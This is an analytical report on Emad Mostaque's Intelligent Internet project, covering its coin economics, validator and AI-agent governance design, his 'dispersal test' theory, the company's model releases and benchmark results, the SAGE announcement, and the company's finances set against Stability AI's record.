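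Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked what a buyer would get back, and whether anyone could exchange a coin for computing power. Mostaque talked about trust and the good the coins would do, but didn't describe a way to redeem them. He calls each coin "collateralized" in the whitepaper, but the term is misleading. A lender can sell collateral when a borrower fails to pay, but nobody can recover computing time a Champion has already used.

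The network itself would create some demand for coins. Users would need them to pay fees on the global ledger, Champions would need them for their stakes, and each national currency would need a reserve of them. But this demand depends on many people using the network. Until then, people who buy coins are either donating to a cause they support or betting that the price will rise.

The halving makes the funding harder to sustain. With five-minute blocks, the network would create about 5.3 million coins in its first year. If twelve Champions shared them equally and the treasury took nothing, each would get about 438,000, and Bulgaria's Champion would have to sell them for around $270 each to cover the quota in the earlier example. Two years later the reward halves, so the price would have to double to cover the same bill, and double again every two years after that. Cheaper AI could offset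 this only if costs fell as fast as the reward.

Mostaque leaves several other numbers open. They include:

- the size of a Champion's stake, and how much of it a cheat would lose
- how many votes a Champion can miss before it loses its license
- the reserve behind each national currency
- the treasury's share of new coins, and its split between grants and coins it destroys

He marks most of these as still to be decided. Without knowing the stake and the penalty, nobody can work out whether fraud would be profitable.

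### Twelve Champions

The network would start with twelve validators, called Champions. If their stakes are equal, eight signatures make a block final, and the safety guarantee holds as long as no more than three Champions are dishonest. Any two groups of eight share at least four members, so with three dishonest Champions, two contradictory blocks could both become final only if at least one honest Champion signed both, which it would refuse to do. Four dishonest Champions could make both blocks look final by signing each one with a different set of four honest Champions. Any five Champions could also halt the network by not signing, and eight acting together could approve worthless receipts.

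Mostaque's design also includes AI agents called Guardians, which include the Sentinels, to oversee the Champions. Guardians investigate disputes, approve new Champions and hold a key that can pause the network in an emergency. They face a renewal vote every six months. Votes are weighted by stake and only Champions post a stake, so the Champions in effect elect the agents that oversee them.

The founding Champions also control the treasury until the Oracle Council takes over. *Intelligent Internet*, an unsigned profile on a crypto rating site, describes the treasury's undecided share as a possible source of centralization. The Council has fifteen seats, each held by an AI agent that does the analysis and votes. Human overseers sign the final transaction. Mostaque does not explain who picks the agents or the overseers, or give a date for the handover.

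Citizens have accounts and agents but apparently no vote. Near the start of the whitepaper, Mostaque promises a "global, replayable vote" on upgrades, but in the detailed procedure only the Council's agents vote, and only Champions, Sentinels and Guilds (expert groups that vet datasets) can propose changes. He gives citizens a much larger role in interviews, telling The Cognitive Revolution that he planned to value each Champion at a dollar and give all its shares to the country's citizens. But the whitepaper's admission rules cover stake, hardware and reliability, not ownership, so a private data-center company or a government could qualify.

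If citizens did get a vote, the network would need to know how many there were. Mostaque claims that allowing one account per citizen prevents people from farming accounts. Without an identity check, however, one person can create a thousand keys and collect a thousand daily quotas. He limits unverified accounts to the minimum quota, but one person can still have many accounts. He also offers an optional passport check that would confirm someone is a unique human without recording the proof on the ledger. Making it compulsory would mostly solve the problem, but it would exclude people without documents.

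The design therefore spreads the operation of AI across countries and devices, but training stays in large clusters. The design would also spread ownership if Mostaque added the citizen shares to the rules. A Champion needs three separate high-speed connections. People at home can lend spare capacity in exchange for priority access and perhaps very small payments.

### His own test

Mostaque has since written a political theory that provides a good standard for judging this design. It is part of *Common Wealth*, a series of four works on personhood, economics, law and the state.

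In *The Last Court*, Mostaque (2026) treats law as a community's organized power to compel people. He expects that machines could take over legal work in a fixed order: research, advice, judging, then enforcement. He calls the problem with this "improvement is capture". Each step would look like progress because the machine would be faster, cheaper and more accurate. But human courts are slow and inconsistent partly because they spread power over many people and leave room for appeals, and a single efficient system would remove those protections along with the faults.

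His "dispersal test" is meant to separate safe improvements from dangerous ones. A change passes if it spreads force over more independent hands and leaves the rules open to challenge, but fails if it concentrates force or freezes the rules, however accurate its results. For example, software that helps a jury decide more accurately passes, while software that replaces the jury fails.

In *The Last Republic*, Mostaque (2026) extends the test to whole political systems. He asks whether anyone outside the people's control can rewrite the rules, whether many independent sources shape what people believe, and whether different people or institutions write the rules, provide for the population and enforce the law.

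Mostaque presents "improvement is capture" as a theorem, but much of the conclusion follows from his definitions. He thinks freedom lies in the friction of human institutions, so a machine that removes friction must reduce freedom. But friction doesn't protect everyone, and a prisoner who waits two years for a trial gains little from a slow court. He also says the concentration of force is measurable in principle, but he provides no scale. The test is still a useful checklist, because a system can work very well and still be impossible to take back.

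The Intelligent Internet gives citizens little control over its rules, at least at launch. Citizens cannot remove the twelve Champions or the fifteen agents on the Council. They can copy the open-source code and start a rival network, but they would have to find their own clusters. Mostaque's long-term plan for at least one Champion per nation would spread control much more widely. With 195 equal Champions, a block would need 130 signatures.

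The design does better on variety, since users can choose among local, national and commercial models. But Mostaque also argues that whoever trains the model a society thinks with has more power than whoever counts its votes, and that transparency is no substitute for several competing systems. By that standard, the base models matter more than the ledger, and adding Champions will not change much if most agents use models from the same two or three developers.

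The Intelligent Internet does worst at keeping powers separate. A National Champion would supply its citizens' AI, issue their local currency, enforce their usage limits and vote on the global ledger. This is uncomfortably close to the combination of powers Mostaque considers most dangerous. He allows for several Champions in one country but doesn't require them, so many people might have only one provider. Requiring at least two would be an obvious improvement.

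The Master Plan's promise to "gift every human with sovereign AI" also conflicts with *The Last Republic*, where Mostaque warns that "a gift makes its giver sovereign". He argues there that people need a right to their share that its providers cannot withdraw. The whitepaper requires Champions to serve the daily quota. But Mostaque does not list failure to do so among the offenses for which a Champion would lose its stake or license, and he gives citizens who are refused service no way to complain.

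## What has Intelligent Internet built, and does Stability AI's record count against it?

By spring 2026, Intelligent Internet had released free software, several small AI models and much of the data behind them, but no part of its cryptocurrency network. A small team can publish software without anyone's permission, but the network also needs national operators, governments and people willing to buy the coin. Stability AI had trouble turning public interest into paying customers.

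### The releases

Mostaque runs Intelligent Internet through L42 Ltd, a London company incorporated on April 14, 2024, about three weeks after he left Stability AI. The project's first major release came almost a year later. Most of the dates below come from IQ.wiki, and the others from the company's own posts.

| Date | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| March 25, 2025 | II-Thought-RL-v0 | About 342,000 problems for training models to reason |
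| May 15, 2025 | II-Medical-8B | Medical model with 8 billion parameters (a 32-billion version followed by July) |
| May 20, 2025 | II-Agent | Assistant that browses the web, writes code and runs programs |
| July 15, 2025 | II-Commons, second version | Searchable library of open knowledge |
| July 17, 2025 | Common Ground | Software for coordinating teams of AI agents |
| August 5, 2025 | II-Search-4B and II-Search-CIR-4B | Research models with 4 billion parameters each |
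| October 2025 | II-Agent web app | Waitlist only at first, then open to everyone |
| Late 2025 | II-Agent Chat | Chat service that runs other companies' models |
| December 18, 2025 | Hosted II-Commons | Online tool for searching scientific papers |
| Winter 2025–26 | II-Agent V1 | First version the company called ready for production |

II-Medical-8B, Intelligent Internet's medical model, is the best example of what Mostaque wants from small models. Intelligent Internet fine-tuned Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on worked medical examples. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. By Intelligent Internet's measurements, the model averages 70.5 percent across ten medical tests, about as good as models four to nine times its size. It runs on an ordinary computer with 8 gigabytes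 of memory, so a patient's records never have to leave the building. Intelligent Internet says the model is for research only, not for treating patients.

The search model, II-Search-4B, shows a larger gain, scoring 91.8 percent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 76.8 percent for the Qwen model the company started from. These figures also come from Intelligent Internet, but anyone can download the models and repeat the tests. OYM Research, the crypto rating site which published the unsigned profile of the project, reports that its reviewer ran the medical model locally and that it worked.

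By OYM Research's count, the company had published nine models and 20 datasets by April 2026, under a license that lets people copy, change and sell them. Mostaque had said that developers should publish their data as well as their weights, and he did so with these releases. But Alibaba has not published the data it used to train Qwen3, the base model, so outsiders can inspect only the data Intelligent Internet added. Any hidden flaw in Qwen3 may therefore remain in the company's models.

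Eight of Intelligent Internet's 22 public repositories were copies of other people's software, so the code is less impressive than the number of projects suggests. OYM Research also counted only five updates to the public code in the previous year. The company released far more than that, so it probably works in private and publishes in batches. Users can still inspect the published code, but they have little say in how it develops.

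### How good is II-Agent?

Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent V1 is Here* reports that the assistant scored 61.8 percent on Terminal-Bench and 45.1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, and calls these results state-of-the-art.

Terminal-Bench measures whether an AI agent can finish jobs by typing commands into a computer. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks inspired by real work, according to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced it. One task, described in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), is to train a small model on Yelp reviews, keep the model file under 150 megabytes and reach 62 percent accuracy on reviews not used in training. The agent must pass every check to get any credit.

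SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent a real software project and a problem to solve in it. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Models may have seen the answers to older coding tests during training, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists this among the problems its test should reduce.

The V1 announcement is undated, but it mentions an image model that OpenAI released in mid-December 2025, and it comes before an April 18, 2026 post on the company's blog. By the end of December, II-Agent was close to the best agents on Terminal-Bench but no longer ahead. Its score was 61.8 percent, or 55 of the 89 tasks. Unbiased AI Bench's *Terminal Bench 2* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 62.9 percent, one task more. It also lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 69.4 percent in January and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 75.1 percent in February.

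The best result in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a leaderboard of the benchmark's initial runs, was 43.7 percent, for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. II-Agent effectively tied with it, because the margin of error on about 730 tasks is nearly four percentage points either way. But II-Agent was well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, which had reached 56.4 percent by December 22, according to Agent Community's *From Chatbots to Persistent Operators* (2025).

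Intelligent Internet does not name the model behind V1's scores. This omission is serious because II-Agent is a harness, the software that lets a model use tools, remember what it has done and try again. The first II-Agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. V1 probably used one of the commercial models the company offered by then, but it could have been any of them.

Results from other agents give a rough idea of how much a harness contributes. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard in mid-2026, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent in OpenAI's harness and 78.2 percent in a standard one. Across the six models tested both ways, changing the harness moved the score by less than half a point to about eight points. In the standard harness, replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with the newer Claude 5 Fable added 14 points. A good harness therefore helps, but most of the ability comes from whoever trained the model.

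By October 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's ranking with 87.6 percent, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Its lead of about 26 points over II-Agent V1 is only approximate because the ranking uses a revised version of the test. Terminal-Bench had by then replaced many of the old tasks because they were too easy for the leading agents.

Although the same ranking is less favorable to Mostaque's product, it supports his view that cheap models are good enough for much of the work people need. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 74.5 percent at 10 cents per task, compared with $1.34 per task for GPT-6 Astra. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 58.4 percent, close to II-Agent's score less than a year earlier. Intelligent Internet had no part in either result.

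### Whose models does it run on?

II-Agent Chat launched with Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Chat*. Users can switch between them mid-conversation or connect their own accounts with other providers. The online version of II-Commons also runs on Gemini 3, according to Intelligent Internet's *Hosted II-Commons Beta* (2025).

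This is consistent with the whitepaper, but commercial models were meant to be only one option, alongside small local models and national clusters. Without the clusters, people have to choose between a small model at home and the companies Mostaque wants them to depend on less.

Users still benefit from being able to switch providers. If one raises its prices or bans them, they can move to another and keep the same software, files and habits. They can also run II-Agent on their own machines and, with some technical skill, connect it to an open model. In the V1 announcement, Intelligent Internet promises "No black boxes. No vendor lock-in." The promise about lock-in is mostly fair. The one about black boxes is true of the harness, but not of the closed models that do most of the reasoning.

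The choice of suppliers also weakens the claim that open models are already good enough. In late 2025, Intelligent Internet wanted its assistant to be popular and used closed models by default. That was probably sensible, since many users would have left if the assistant had been noticeably worse than ChatGPT. If DeepSeek's models can now do most of the same tasks for a fraction of the price, switching the default to an open model would be the easiest way for Mostaque to act on his own argument, and it would not require a coin.

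### SAGE

SAGE, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, is the company's most prominent attempt to work with governments. The Future Investment Initiative (FII) Institute, a nonprofit that OYM Research links to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced it in Riyadh on October 28, 2025. According to the FII Institute (2025), officials would use SAGE to simulate a policy's social and economic effects before adopting it, and local developers could add tools for schools, hospitals or transport.

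The institute credits unnamed "global AI experts" and mentions neither Mostaque nor his company. Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Beta Now Open* says that Mostaque announced SAGE at the conference with Peter Diamandis, an FII board member. The omission is notable because Mostaque has a history of claiming partnerships that the supposed partners knew nothing about. But the institute did announce the same product at its own conference, which is much better evidence than Stability AI had for its supposed partnership with UNESCO.

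The institute promised an early version of SAGE at the G20 meeting in Johannesburg in November 2025 and a full public launch at its 2026 conference. OYM Research still described SAGE as unshipped on April 27, 2026, so the early version was either delayed or kept private. Neither October 2025 announcement names a government that had agreed to use SAGE. By May 19, 2026, Intelligent Internet's *Augmented Intelligence* listed it among the company's projects, again without naming a government.

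If a government adopts SAGE, Mostaque will face his own question about sovereignty, because a country that tests its laws on a foreign company's simulator depends on that company's assumptions about how its people behave. Open code would help, because local economists could check and change those assumptions. A government seeking independence would still have reason to hesitate if the simulator came from an organization tied to another country's sovereign wealth fund.

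### The ledger and the money

OYM Research found no ledger, coin, validators or test network on April 27, 2026. It also found no candidates for the twelve National Champions, no process for choosing them and no launch date. This is one anonymous review, but the company's website supports it. On May 19, the site's list of releases included models, agents, datasets and SAGE, but nothing from the cryptocurrency network. A later launch is possible, but the company would have had to move very quickly.

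A crypto token with the ticker "II" exists on the Solana blockchain, but according to OYM Research it is unofficial and unrelated to Foundation Coin.

Intelligent Internet seems to have focused on other work. The newest posts on its blog in May 2026 covered a system for long-running agents, a tool that turns a one-sentence idea into a film, and Logos, a research system whose first results were in theoretical physics. These may be good projects, but none of them involves recruiting a National Champion or testing whether Proof-of-Benefit works.

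L42's accounts also show very little money. It filed as a micro-company, the smallest category in British law, for the period to April 30, 2025. CorpSignals' *L42 Ltd*, a commercial copy of the official register, lists 15 staff and current assets (cash and anything the company expects to turn into cash within a year) of £263,331, or roughly $350,000. Each participant in Covenant-72B, the large training run over the internet, needed a machine that cost about $50 an hour to rent. L42's current assets would have paid for one such machine for less than ten months.

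These accounts are an incomplete guide to what Mostaque can spend because they are old, cover one company, and do not show whether he can put in more of his own money. OYM Research found no disclosed outside funding and suggested that he might be paying for the project himself. The accounts for the year to April 2026 are due by the end of January 2027 and should show whether the company has grown. As of the last filing, L42 could pay a small team to fine-tune models but could not come close to building a national computing cluster.

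### The case against trusting him again

OYM Research's general objection is that Mostaque has a habit of "vision that outruns execution". Stability AI also had a grand plan and fast early progress before it ran into financial and governance trouble. The more specific objections come from people judging Stability AI, so applying them to Intelligent Internet is an inference, though a fair one.

Stability AI gave away its models, and its computing costs in 2023 were nine times its revenue, according to Forbes's figures. Intelligent Internet also gives away its models. It has added a hosted assistant, and the companies that run the assistant's models bill Intelligent Internet for usage unless users bring their own accounts. OYM Research gave the project zero out of 25 for sustainable revenue.

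Mostaque also promised national AI models at Stability AI but never delivered them. The new plan requires much more from the same kind of partner. A National Champion must build a cluster, post a stake in a new currency and serve every citizen for free.

Stability AI's record also raises doubts about the reliability of what Mostaque tells investors. Lightspeed had complained of inconsistent figures at the company. Anyone considering Foundation Coin would have to rely on his description of a network with unknown costs and no identified operators. They have more reason for caution than Stability AI's first investors, who could at least see a popular product.

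### The case for giving him another chance

The best defense of Stability AI's record is that the company delivered something people wanted. OYM Research puts downloads of Stable Diffusion at more than 100 million. Artists, hobbyists and other companies got a great deal of value from it, though Stability AI captured little. If Mostaque's aim is public benefit, a free model can succeed even if it loses money. But Stability AI's investors and unpaid suppliers bore the losses, and they had not agreed to subsidize a public good.

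Mostaque also says he was a poor fit as chief executive and blames the company's private form, because he thinks private companies have the wrong incentives. This is a reasonable explanation of why a research-minded founder might do better with a small open-source project. Intelligent Internet's team of about 15 people released useful work every month or two in 2025, which supports that explanation.

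But he has not changed how his company is governed. OYM Research identifies Mostaque as L42's only director, and CorpSignals lists a single owner with at least 75 percent of the shares, almost certainly him. When he resigned from Stability AI, he said he had too much power over it. An investor on its board had told the company to replace him, but nobody at L42 is in a position to do that. He could fix this long before any ledger exists by appointing independent directors or publishing full accounts.

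The objections about partnerships, inconsistent figures and missing national models mainly concern Mostaque's reliability. They are good reasons to wait for signed contracts before believing in a National Champion, but they have no bearing on whether concentrated AI is safe. A more careful founder could use the same open code to pursue the same goal.

The funding objection also applies to the thesis, because even an honest and well-organized founder would have to pay for compute. Mostaque does have a new answer to this objection, which is that coin sales would supply the revenue that giving away Stable Diffusion did not. In the Master Plan, Intelligent Internet says its currency "funds an arsenal of open intelligence".

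### Who would pay

Stability AI's costs were projected to exceed its revenue by $142 million in 2023. With five-minute blocks, the new network would have to sell every coin from its first year at an average of $27 to cover a gap that size, and at twice that price after the first halving. People have paid far more than this for a bitcoin, but Bitcoin had years to build demand, and no hospital relied on its early price to cover a computing bill.

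The coin therefore moves the funding problem to coin buyers. Like Stability AI's investors, they would be paying for chips and electricity, but with fewer rights. Coatue had a seat on Stability AI's board for a time and could demand to know what the company was paying its executives. Under the whitepaper, an ordinary coin holder would have no such power, so an unhappy buyer could only sell.

Some buyers might accept this. Donors to cancer research don't expect dividends either, and a coin that could be resold might attract people who would never donate. A coin also has one advantage over venture capital, because its holders could not force the network to start charging for its models. But they could all sell at once when the price fell, which is when the network would most need the money.

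Public AI also has other ways to pay for compute. Marin's compute came from a single foundation, and governments already build supercomputers with taxes. Both give a few people a lot of influence, which Mostaque would dislike, but neither depends on the coin's price rising. If the coin fails, the case for publicly owned AI could still be right, but its supporters would have to persuade donors or taxpayers to fund it.
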